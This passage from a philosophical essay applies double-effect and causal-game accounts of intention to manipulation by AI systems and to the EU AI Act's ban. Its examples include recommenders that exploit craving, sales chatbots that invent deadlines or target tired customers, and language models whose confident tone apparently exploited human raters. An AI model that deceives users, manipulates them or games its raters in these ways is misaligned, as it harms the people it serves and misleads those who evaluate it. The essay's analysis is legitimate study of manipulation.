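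In another such case, credited to David Lewis, a bomber knows that the enemy's leaders will see his bombs explode over a city and conclude that the city is destroyed. The explosion happens an instant before anyone below dies, so the deaths play no part in convincing the leaders.

We can do the same with craving by dividing it more finely. Suppose addictive content exerts a pull that keeps the user watching and also makes her abandon her plans for the evening. As in the earlier version, she is in the mood 80% of the time. Guaranteeing the pull on the other evenings raises the helpful policy's value from 0.8 to 1.0. Guaranteeing only that she abandons her plans leaves it at 0.8, since she might abandon them and still not watch.

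| Agent | What achieves the goal | Harm | What happens if we guarantee only the harm | Does the agent intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | the deaths make the civilians seem dead | deaths | the enemy surrenders | yes |
| Trapped cavers | the man's body no longer blocks the exit | death | they are still trapped | no |
| Lewis's bomber | the leaders see the explosion | deaths | the leaders see nothing | no |
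| Recommender | the pull keeps the user watching | abandoned plans | she doesn't watch | no |

In the last three rows, the agent intends something that sounds harmless, and the harm that always comes with it is not on the causal path to the agent's utility. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes this as the common worry about double effect, that what looked like an intended bad effect turns out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a bad effect the agent only foresees. Even the terror bomber could use this defence if we redrew his model so that the blast had two separate effects, making people lie still, which the enemy sees, and killing them.

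### Replies to the closeness problem

The traditional reply is that an agent also intends whatever is very close to what it strictly intends. On this view, the cavers intend the man's death because nobody could survive being blown to pieces. Foot accepts that it is hard to say how close is close enough, and Fischer and colleagues call this notion of closeness obscure.

In a causal game, we could apply this reply by merging the variables for blowing the man up and killing him, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did for an agent who can't imagine the trolley hitting a man without killing him. The cavers would then intend both. But we can't merge variables just because the events they represent always happen together. Everyone on board dies whenever the plane owner's bomb destroys his plane, and merging the two would imply that he directly intends the deaths. We would then lose the distinction between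 direct and oblique intent that the definition was meant to capture.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over two medical cases. Defenders of double effect have held that a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb only foresees the death of the fetus, while a doctor who performs an abortion to save a woman's life intends it. Critics find it hard to see why the death isn't a side effect in both cases, or a means in both. The encyclopedia concludes that no clear resolution has emerged.

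Warren Quinn tried to avoid relying on closeness. He called it direct agency when an agent deliberately involves victims in something to serve its own purpose and they are harmed as a result. He thought this harder to justify, whether or not the agent intends the harm itself. Lewis's bomber acts as a direct agent because he means to explode his bombs over the people in the city.

Fischer and colleagues reply with a case that itself involves minor manipulation. Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library but feels awkward because Sam is there, so he gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at a coffeehouse. On the way there, a drunk driver kills Sam. Jack meets Quinn's conditions because he deliberately involved Sam in something that served his own purpose, and Sam died as a result. But Jack did not aim at anything like Sam's death. Fischer and colleagues think he would resemble the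 tactical bomber even if he had known about the drunk drivers and foreseen the crash.

Requiring the harm to come from the very thing that served the agent's purpose would exclude Jack, because Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose but the drive killed Sam. It would also exclude the terror bomber, whose purpose was served by the civilians seeming dead. To exclude Jack and still include the bomber, we would have to say how closely the useful part and the harmful part must be connected, which is the question Quinn hoped to avoid.

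Fischer and colleagues also alter Lewis's case. In their version, the plane creates an optical illusion on its final approach that convinces the leaders, and the bombs then drop automatically. The bomber no longer needs to involve the civilians in anything, but what he does seems just as bad.

Quinn's approach is attractive for the recommender because we needn't ask whether the system intended the user to abandon her plans. The system deliberately gets her to watch, her watching serves its purpose, and she abandons her plans as a result. But the same is true of a helpful recommender if an excellent drama it suggests keeps her up too late. According to Fischer and colleagues, Quinn also requires the agent to violate one of the victim's rights. This could separate the two recommenders, but only if we had already shown that she has a right not to be influenced by craving, and then we would hardly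 need the definition.

Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that critics have exaggerated the problem of closeness and that double effect doesn't need a criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* takes the opposite view. It distinguishes several versions of the objection, combines two of them into a dilemma, and maintains that nobody has solved it.

### Intending one of two equivalent outcomes

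Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue in *Hyperintensional Intention* that an agent who knows that craving and watching always go together can still intend one without the other. Their theory is "hyperintensional", meaning that it can distinguish between statements even when they are true in exactly the same possible circumstances.

The paper gives the example of a citizen who pays her taxes to stay out of trouble. In her country, the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so her taxes are paid if and only if her money goes on ceremonies. She knows this and intends to pay her taxes, but she may not intend to fund the ceremonies. Similarly, a patient who accepts a treatment that gives him a 50% chance of keeping his teeth doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them.

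Neither of them is ignorant of anything, so Khaitovich and Özgün explain these cases by saying that we intend only what we think we control. The citizen controls whether she pays, but not what the monarch does with the money. Khaitovich and Özgün anticipate the objection that she could keep her money away from the ceremonies by not paying. They point to recent accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if she can bring it about and her actions are central to explaining why it happens.

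Control matters less in their third example. A customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13), which the clerk knows leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. He intends to hand over the right ticket, but he doesn't intend the customer to leave from platform 2 or at 13:00, because he is only looking for a number in a pile of 48 tickets.

In their logic, an agent intends an outcome if two conditions hold:

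1. The outcome occurs in every possible world in which the agent's intentions are satisfied.
2. The outcome is at least a partial solution to the decision problem the agent is working on.

Beddor and Goldstein earlier proposed a similar theory, in which a decision problem is a way of dividing the possible worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün object that two simple statements true in the same worlds divide the worlds in the same way, so the theory can't distinguish the statements. They instead treat decision problems as basic objects and specify directly which outcomes help solve which problems.

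The model in the proof fits the recommender if we relabel it. The three problems become getting the user to watch, making her crave more, and doing both. Watching helps solve the first and third problems, and craving helps solve the second and third. A system working on the third problem intends both the watching and the craving, while a system working only on the first intends the watching but not the craving, even though the two always occur together.

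Causal games can express part of this. A variable has a place in a graph as well as a value in each setting, so two variables can always have the same values and still have different effects. In the tax example, paying leads to avoiding a penalty and, separately, to funding the ceremonies. If the citizen's money were guaranteed to fund the ceremonies whether or not she paid, she would still pay to avoid the penalty, so she doesn't intend to fund them. Her money can't fund the ceremonies in practice unless she pays, but an intervention on a causal model can break that link.

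Causal games can't represent a difference between two descriptions of a single variable. A patient's 50% chance of keeping their teeth is the same as a 50% chance of losing them, so no intervention could guarantee one without the other. We can get a sensible answer only by modelling whether the patient keeps their teeth, instead of the chance that they do. As with the robot surgeon, the patient then intends the good result if it happens, but not the bad one.

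Suppose "keeping the user engaged" and "making her crave more" are two names for the same state of mind. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a recommender that intends one intends the other, because both phrases refer to the same variable. In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, the recommender could intend the first without intending the second. The logic may be closer to how we describe people's aims, but the causal treatment is better for judging manipulation, since a company shouldn't be able to remove an intention from its product by describing the intended outcome differently.

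Under this logic, an agent that intends an outcome also intends the known consequences that help solve the problem it is working on. A system that searched for ways to make users crave more would intend the craving, whatever else it was trying to do. But the logic takes the agent's decision problem as given, and for a trained system we would have to find out what that problem is.

### Whose concepts to use

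Ward and colleagues say that an observer can assess an agent's intentions only if the observer's causal model corresponds to the agent's own. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. A system may not distinguish a person's beliefs from her preferences, or either of them from itself, and it may use concepts that no human has. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if it has that effect. Translating its concepts into ours could take an impractical amount of computation, or be impossible.

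For example, a recommender might not represent craving but might track whether a user is likely to reopen the app within a minute. If guaranteeing this pattern of quick reopening would make the helpful policy as good as the addictive one, the recommender intends the pattern. Whether it also intends craving depends on whether we treat the pattern as the craving itself, an effect of it, or something that merely accompanies it. The same choice arose for the cavers and the fat man, except that we can't ask the recommender what it had in mind.

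Researchers can sometimes look inside a system for its concepts. Carroll and colleagues cite work on agents that learned to play capture-the-flag, whose internal activity tracked facts such as the status of the flag, and on language models that learned to represent the state of a board from written records of games. These are favourable cases because the researchers already knew which facts mattered in the game, whereas nobody has a list of the facts that matter about a user's state of mind.

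We can also test a system's behavior without knowing its concepts. With a small penalty to avoid ties, the addictive policy might earn 0.95. We then give the recommender users whose craving increases regardless of what it shows them. If craving causes watching, the helpful policy earns 1.0 and an optimal system switches to it. If craving is only a by-product, the helpful policy still earns 0.8 and the system keeps showing addictive content. But this test requires users whose craving doesn't depend on the content, and no such users exist if craving and watching always occur together.

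Someone still has to decide what to test for, and the developer, who knows the system best, has an interest in the answer. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses a "sophisticated" terror bomber who adjusts his intentions to fit the doctrine. He intends to make people appear dead, so that their actual deaths count as side effects. A developer could do the same on a system's behalf by choosing variables so that the harm is not on a causal path to the system's utility.

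Critics of the system aren't neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. When a bystander diverts a trolley to save five people and kills one man, many people think he merely foresaw the death, but would say he intended it if he had diverted the trolley to save a rare wildflower. Someone who already thinks a recommender is manipulative may likewise be too quick to draw an arrow from craving to watching.

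It would help to fix the variables before testing the system, and to have people other than its developer choose them. A reasonable rule is to use separate variables for two things only if we can describe a change that would affect one and not the other. The monarch could spend the taxes on roads, so paying taxes and funding ceremonies get separate variables. Nobody could be blown to pieces and live, so the cavers' model should have one variable for both the man being blown to pieces and his death, which means the cavers intend his death.

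The rule has a less welcome result in the recommender case. One user may have planned to read and may resent the pull that keeps her watching, while another had no plans and enjoys it. The pull can occur without any plans being abandoned, so the two are separate variables. The recommender intends the pull for both users, and its objective doesn't depend on whether they wanted it.

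## Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

A recommender trained only to keep people watching has no stake in whether they are glad they watched. Some philosophers think this kind of indifference is also what makes people manipulative, and that a manipulator needn't be aiming at anything wrong with the target's reasoning. This leads to an objection to definitions based on intention:

1. Some manipulators do not aim at any fault in the target's reasoning.
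2. The causal definitions treat an effect as intended only if it was one of the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.
3. So a definition of manipulation that requires the agent to intend such a fault will miss these manipulators.

### Influence without regard for reasons

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Marcia Baron says that a manipulator need only aim to get another person to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it. Baron adds that the manipulator may not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she doesn't consciously intend to. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated intentions.

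These cases suggest that manipulators needn't be conscious of what they are doing. That isn't enough to support the objection, because the causal definitions don't mention consciousness. If Joan would stop sending presents once her relatives felt guilty anyway, she behaviourally intends their guilt, whatever she tells herself.

Michael Klenk's cases are harder to explain away. Klenk says in *(Online) Manipulation* that someone manipulates a person if he wants her to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method reveals any reasons she has for it, so that he would have used the same method even if it had revealed none. In the version of Janice's story that Klenk discusses, her father thinks her guilt is appropriate, so he doesn't manipulate her on Noggle's 1996 account, but Klenk thinks he does.

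Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* adds the example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants them to eat well but doesn't care whether they choose the food for poor reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls this attitude indifference, because his earlier word, "carelessness", made manipulators sound lazy. A manipulator may plan every word and still not care whether those words give the victim a good reason.

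Moti Gorin gives the objection only partial support. According to the encyclopedia, he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and thinks it needn't bypass or subvert the target's rationality. *Interpersonal Manipulation* illustrates this with a politician who wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, which she doesn't care about. The voters' reasoning isn't faulty. But because of "deliberately", Gorin's account still requires some intention. In another of his examples, which Klenk quotes, a man openly drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic and offers her drinks, so that she will relapse and lose a promotion to him. This shows that manipulation can be open, but the man is still aiming at a weakness.

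Software may provide clearer cases, in which no designer has to want the effect on users. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones increase purchases. It could end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a recommender might steer users into a long video series because people are reluctant to abandon something they have already spent time on. They also mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because the tone fooled the people who rated their answers during training.

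We could respond by dropping the requirement of intention, or by keeping it and concluding that these systems don't manipulate anyone. The encyclopedia also describes compromises, in which machines manipulate in a looser sense or count as manipulative because their designers took too little care. Klenk suspects that machines may be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most AI systems can't comprehend causality, let alone what makes something a reason. He wrote this before today's language models, which can at least tell a customer why a product might suit her. We don't yet know whether they do so because those are her reasons or because it makes the sale.

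### Faults that are means, and faults that were already there

The second premise is true, but it excludes fewer manipulators than it seems to, because an agent that is indifferent to reasons can still intend a fault as a means. Suppose a chatbot gets a reward of 10 for selling an insurance policy to a customer who has good reasons to buy it. She will buy if she understands what the policy covers or if she feels hurried. Explaining the policy reduces the chatbot's reward by 2, and falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight reduces it by 1. The chatbot therefore gets 9 from the false deadline, 8 from the explanation, and 0 from silence.

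If she were sure to feel hurried anyway, silence would be worth 10. The chatbot therefore intends her to feel hurried, even though a sale made for good reasons would be worth just as much to it. The same reasoning applies to the algorithm that tests page designs, if we count its selection process as part of the agent. If it keeps a confusing page because confusion increases sales, and would drop it if users were going to be confused anyway, it behaviourally intends the confusion.

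The objection also doesn't apply to the causal definition of deception, since the agent needn't intend the target's false belief.

Some faults, however, fall outside the definition of intention. One kind is a weakness that the target already has. Suppose customers are tired on half of all evenings. Tired customers buy whatever the chatbot offers, and alert ones never buy. The chatbot can tell them apart and makes offers only to the tired ones. Each sale earns 10 and each offer costs 1, so the chatbot earns ½ × 9 = 4.5 on average. If the tired customers were sure to buy anyway, it would earn more by staying silent (½ × 10 = 5), so it intends the sales. But it can't intend the tiredness, because nothing it does affects how tired anyone is. The cafeteria manager likewise relies on a habit that the pupils already have.

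We could intervene on the mechanism instead of guaranteeing an outcome, so that tiredness no longer makes people buy. If the chatbot then stopped making offers to tired customers, we could conclude that it had been exploiting their tiredness, although it never intended them to be tired.

Definitions that require an intended fault also miss faults that are side effects. For example, addictive content might make a user abandon her plans, even though she keeps watching only because the content holds her attention. The objection therefore succeeds against these definitions, but only for faults that the agent exploits but didn't cause, and for faults that it causes but doesn't need to achieve its goal.

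### The case for requiring intent

Carroll and colleagues note that if manipulation does not require intent, even a random exploratory act could count as manipulation. Suppose our chatbot is still trying out actions and chooses among silence, explanation and the false deadline with equal probability. If it happens to choose the deadline and makes a sale, it seems wrong to say that it manipulated the customer.

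Adding a requirement of intent doesn't automatically exclude this case. The random policy earns (0 + 8 + 9)/3, or about 5.7, while permanent silence earns 0. If we guarantee a sale both when the chatbot would have explained and when it would have mentioned the deadline, silence earns ⅔ × 10, or about 6.7. Guaranteeing only one of these sales gives silence about 3.3, which is less than the random policy earns, so we need both. Ward and colleagues' subjective definition therefore implies that the chatbot intentionally causes the sale when it mentions the deadline. The calculation assumes that an agent adopted its policy to gain utility, which isn't true here. The behavioural definition gives the right answer, because the chatbot would still choose at random even if the sale were certain.

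Accidents only justify requiring some intention. Baron and Klenk already require the manipulator to aim at getting the target to do something, and a system that acts at random has no such aim. Once training has rewarded the chatbot for mentioning the deadline and it does so regularly, we can no longer call the behavior an accident.

Renzo's account offers a better reason for requiring the agent to intend the fault itself. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. Someone who is merely indifferent to her reasons doesn't intend to interfere. This may explain why scheming is worse than indifference. But the account would also imply that the cafeteria manager and the page-testing algorithm don't manipulate anyone, which is the point in dispute.

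### Adding foreseen side effects

One fix is to count oblique intent as well as direct intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it foresees that effect as almost certain, as the plane owner foresaw the deaths on board.

> Oblique manipulation occurs when the agent intentionally causes the target's decision in e, its policy also causes a fault in her state of mind in e, and this fault was almost certain according to the agent's own model.

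This works well for the recommender whose content makes users abandon plans they still think they should keep. If the recommender's model includes this effect, we no longer have to argue whether the effect is close enough to the pull to count as intended.

But the definition also covers honest people who bring bad news. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that he has cancer, intending to get his consent to surgery and foreseeing that he will panic and greatly overestimate the danger. She has only told him the truth. To defend her, we would want to ask whether she could have told him more kindly, and foresight alone doesn't settle that.

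Oblique intent also leaves out Baron's reckless manipulator, who takes a risk without being almost certain of the result. Suppose a chatbot sends a sales message that misleads one customer in a hundred. It has no oblique intent to mislead any particular customer. But if we model 1,000 customers together, the probability that it misleads at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. The chatbot now obliquely intends to mislead somebody, although its behaviour is the same. We could lower the threshold to one in a hundred, but then most teachers would count as obliquely intending to mislead, because they know that some of their pupils will misunderstand.

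Foresight is also difficult to test for. The test for behavioural intention can't detect it, because guaranteeing a side effect doesn't change what an agent does, whether or not the agent foresaw the effect. We could reward a system for avoiding the side effect and see whether it succeeds, but this might only show that it can learn to predict the effect. A foresight criterion would also miss the systems that take least account of their users, because a system whose model contains nothing about users' states of mind doesn't foresee faults in them.

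### Defining manipulation by a missing intention

*Interpersonal Manipulation* proposes looking for what the manipulator fails to intend, and suggests using causal models to test for this. Klenk doesn't build such a model, but we can express a version of his idea using Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. Let G equal 1 if the target grasps the reasons she has for her decision, and 0 otherwise.

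> Missing intention: in setting e, an agent manipulates a target into making decision d if
>
> 1. the agent intentionally causes her to make decision d in e, and
> 2. there is no reference policy for which the agent intentionally causes G = 1 in e.

The chatbot that uses the false deadline meets both conditions. If the customer were sure to buy, silence would be worth 10, so the chatbot intends the sale. She doesn't understand the cover, so the chatbot can't have intentionally caused her to understand it.

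Now suppose the chatbot's developers prevent it from mentioning deadlines, so it explains the cover instead. Explaining is worth 8 to the chatbot, but if the customer were sure to understand the cover anyway, she would buy it and silence would be worth 10. The chatbot therefore intends her to understand, as a means to the sale, and isn't manipulating her. This seems right, even though the chatbot's only goal is to make sales.

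Intending the customer to understand is a defence under this definition, so the choice of reference policies matters in a new way. Adding reference policies can only add intentions, so a company would want a small reference set when we ask whether its system intends the sale, and a large one when we ask whether it intends the customer to understand. We should therefore use the same set for both questions.

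#### Understanding as a means or as an end

Klenk sets a stricter standard in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. He says that an influencer who cares about reasons would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed any. The politician with the good arguments passes this test if only good arguments can win over these voters, so he adds a second condition, that whatever method the influencer had chosen would have revealed reasons. She fails this condition if she would have used empty slogans had they worked better. Klenk says that a manipulator may reveal reasons because it is effective, but never as a final end.

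To capture this, we can replace the second condition of the definition.

The stricter second condition is that the agent would not intentionally cause G = 1 in e if we fixed the target's decision at d in every setting.

When the sale is guaranteed, the chatbot still gets 8 for explaining the cover but gets 10 for staying silent, so it no longer has a reason to explain. By the stricter standard, the chatbot manipulates the customer by telling her the truth, and a teacher who explains long division only to improve her school's exam results manipulates her pupils.

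This happens with any agent whose utility depends on the target only through her decision. Once the decision is fixed, her understanding can't affect the agent's utility, so the agent can't intend for her to understand. A recommender whose utility depends only on whether users watch therefore counts as manipulating every user it gets to watch, whatever it shows them.

The more lenient version can distinguish the helpful recommender from the addictive one only if the user has a chance to judge what she is offered. Suppose she reads a description of a drama and starts watching because she sees that she would like it. The helpful recommender gets her to watch by getting her to see this, so it intends for her to see it. If the app instead starts playing the drama and she doesn't turn it off, she may never consider whether she has a reason to watch. The helpful recommender then counts as manipulative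 too.

| Case | Manipulation if understanding must be intended at all? | Manipulation if it must be intended as an end? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot uses a false deadline | yes | yes |
| Chatbot explains the cover to get the sale | no | yes |
| Recommender shows addictive content | yes | yes |
| Helpful recommender, user reads descriptions | no | yes |
| Helpful recommender, content starts automatically | yes | yes |
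| Dentist's reminder to a patient who knows why she should go | yes | yes |

#### The harmless reminder

The classification in the last row is clearly wrong. A dentist's scheduling system sends a patient a message so that she will turn up tomorrow. She would know why she should go whatever the system did, so the system doesn't intentionally cause her to grasp her reasons, and the definition therefore counts it as manipulating her.

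Klenk thinks reminders from the meditation app Headspace are manipulative if the company uses them to increase engagement no matter what, but not if it uses them to show people that they have reasons to meditate. To tell these cases apart, he asks whether the designers would have chosen the messages even if they had revealed no reasons. He writes that "no" would indicate manipulation, but by his own definition it should be "yes", so this is presumably a slip.

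Requiring that the target not already grasp her reasons would exempt the dentist, but it would also exempt Janice's father. Janice already knows that her parents will worry, which is a reason to cancel her trip, and open guilt trips like this are one of Klenk's main arguments for his account. The requirement would also make the verdict depend on what the target already knows. If the insurance customer had read up on the policy the night before, the chatbot's false deadline would no longer count as manipulation. Klenk makes a similar objection to the hidden-influence account, which implies that a victim who sees through the trick was never being manipulated.

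Alternatively, G could record whether the target has her reasons in mind when she decides. The dentist's message works by reminding the patient of her appointment, so the system intends her to have her reasons in mind and doesn't count as manipulative. But Janice's father also keeps reminding her of his worry, so he wouldn't count as manipulative either. To distinguish the two cases, the definition would need G to record whether the target gives each reason the weight it deserves. Someone would then have to say how much weight a parent's worry deserves, so the definition would need an ideal after all.

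#### Too much and too little

Even the more lenient version covers too much. It counts shouting "duck!" at someone about to walk into a branch as manipulation, because you intend her to duck but don't intend her to understand why first. Klenk accepts that his account covers many sales and much of what parents do with young children. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that we should decide separately when it is. This reply is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful for accusing anyone. If the shouted warning and the false deadline are both manipulation, then calling the deadline manipulation doesn't explain what is wrong with it. According to the encyclopedia, calling an influence manipulation in ordinary conversation also usually implies disapproval.

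The lenient version also misses some obvious manipulation. Suppose the customer will buy only if she both understands the cover and feels hurried, so the chatbot explains the cover honestly and then invents a deadline. The chatbot intends her understanding as a means, so the definition doesn't count this as manipulation. Klenk's definition avoids this problem because it concerns the method of influence, which lets us judge the explanation and the deadline separately. In a causal game, we could do the same by modelling them as separate decisions and testing each one. This change seems necessary because real salespeople often mix good reasons with bad ones.

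### The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

Legislators also have to decide whether manipulation requires intent. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act that would ban certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting someone's behaviour. Franklin and colleagues quote this text, which was the Parliament's proposal and not the final version of the Act passed in 2024.

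The proposal thus requires that the technique be chosen on purpose, but its effect on behaviour need not be intended. This is almost the reverse of Baron's account, in which the manipulator intends to influence the target's behaviour but is reckless about technique. Whether the ban would cover Baron's manipulator depends on how we read "purposefully". If it is enough to use the technique on purpose, the ban could cover the chatbot with the false deadline. If someone must choose the technique because it is manipulative, the ban might not cover an algorithm that keeps whatever techniques increase sales.

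The proposal doesn't attach the word "purposefully" to subliminal techniques, or to its separate ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as their age or their social or economic situation. That ban also covers systems that distort behaviour only as an effect, so it better suits an agent that exploits a weakness without causing it, like the chatbot that sells to tired customers. However, it is unclear whether tiredness would count as a vulnerability.

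It also matters whose purpose we look for. Franklin and colleagues look for it in the system's behaviour, asking whether we can understand the system as planning how its influence will serve some objective. A regulator taking this approach wouldn't have to prove what an engineer had in mind, but would have to infer intentions from behaviour, which is difficult. *Manipulation and the AI Act* warns that it may be impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. Even if the law doesn't require intent, it might still matter in practice. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who observes that most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent, but that courts still treat proof of it as key evidence.

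The Parliament's text has other conditions that keep ordinary influence out of the ban. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. A dentist's reminder or an honest explanation of an insurance policy doesn't impair anyone's ability to decide. But the harm requirement also protects some manipulators. If the chatbot uses a false deadline to sell a customer a policy she had good reason to buy, she may suffer no significant harm, in which case the ban would not apply.
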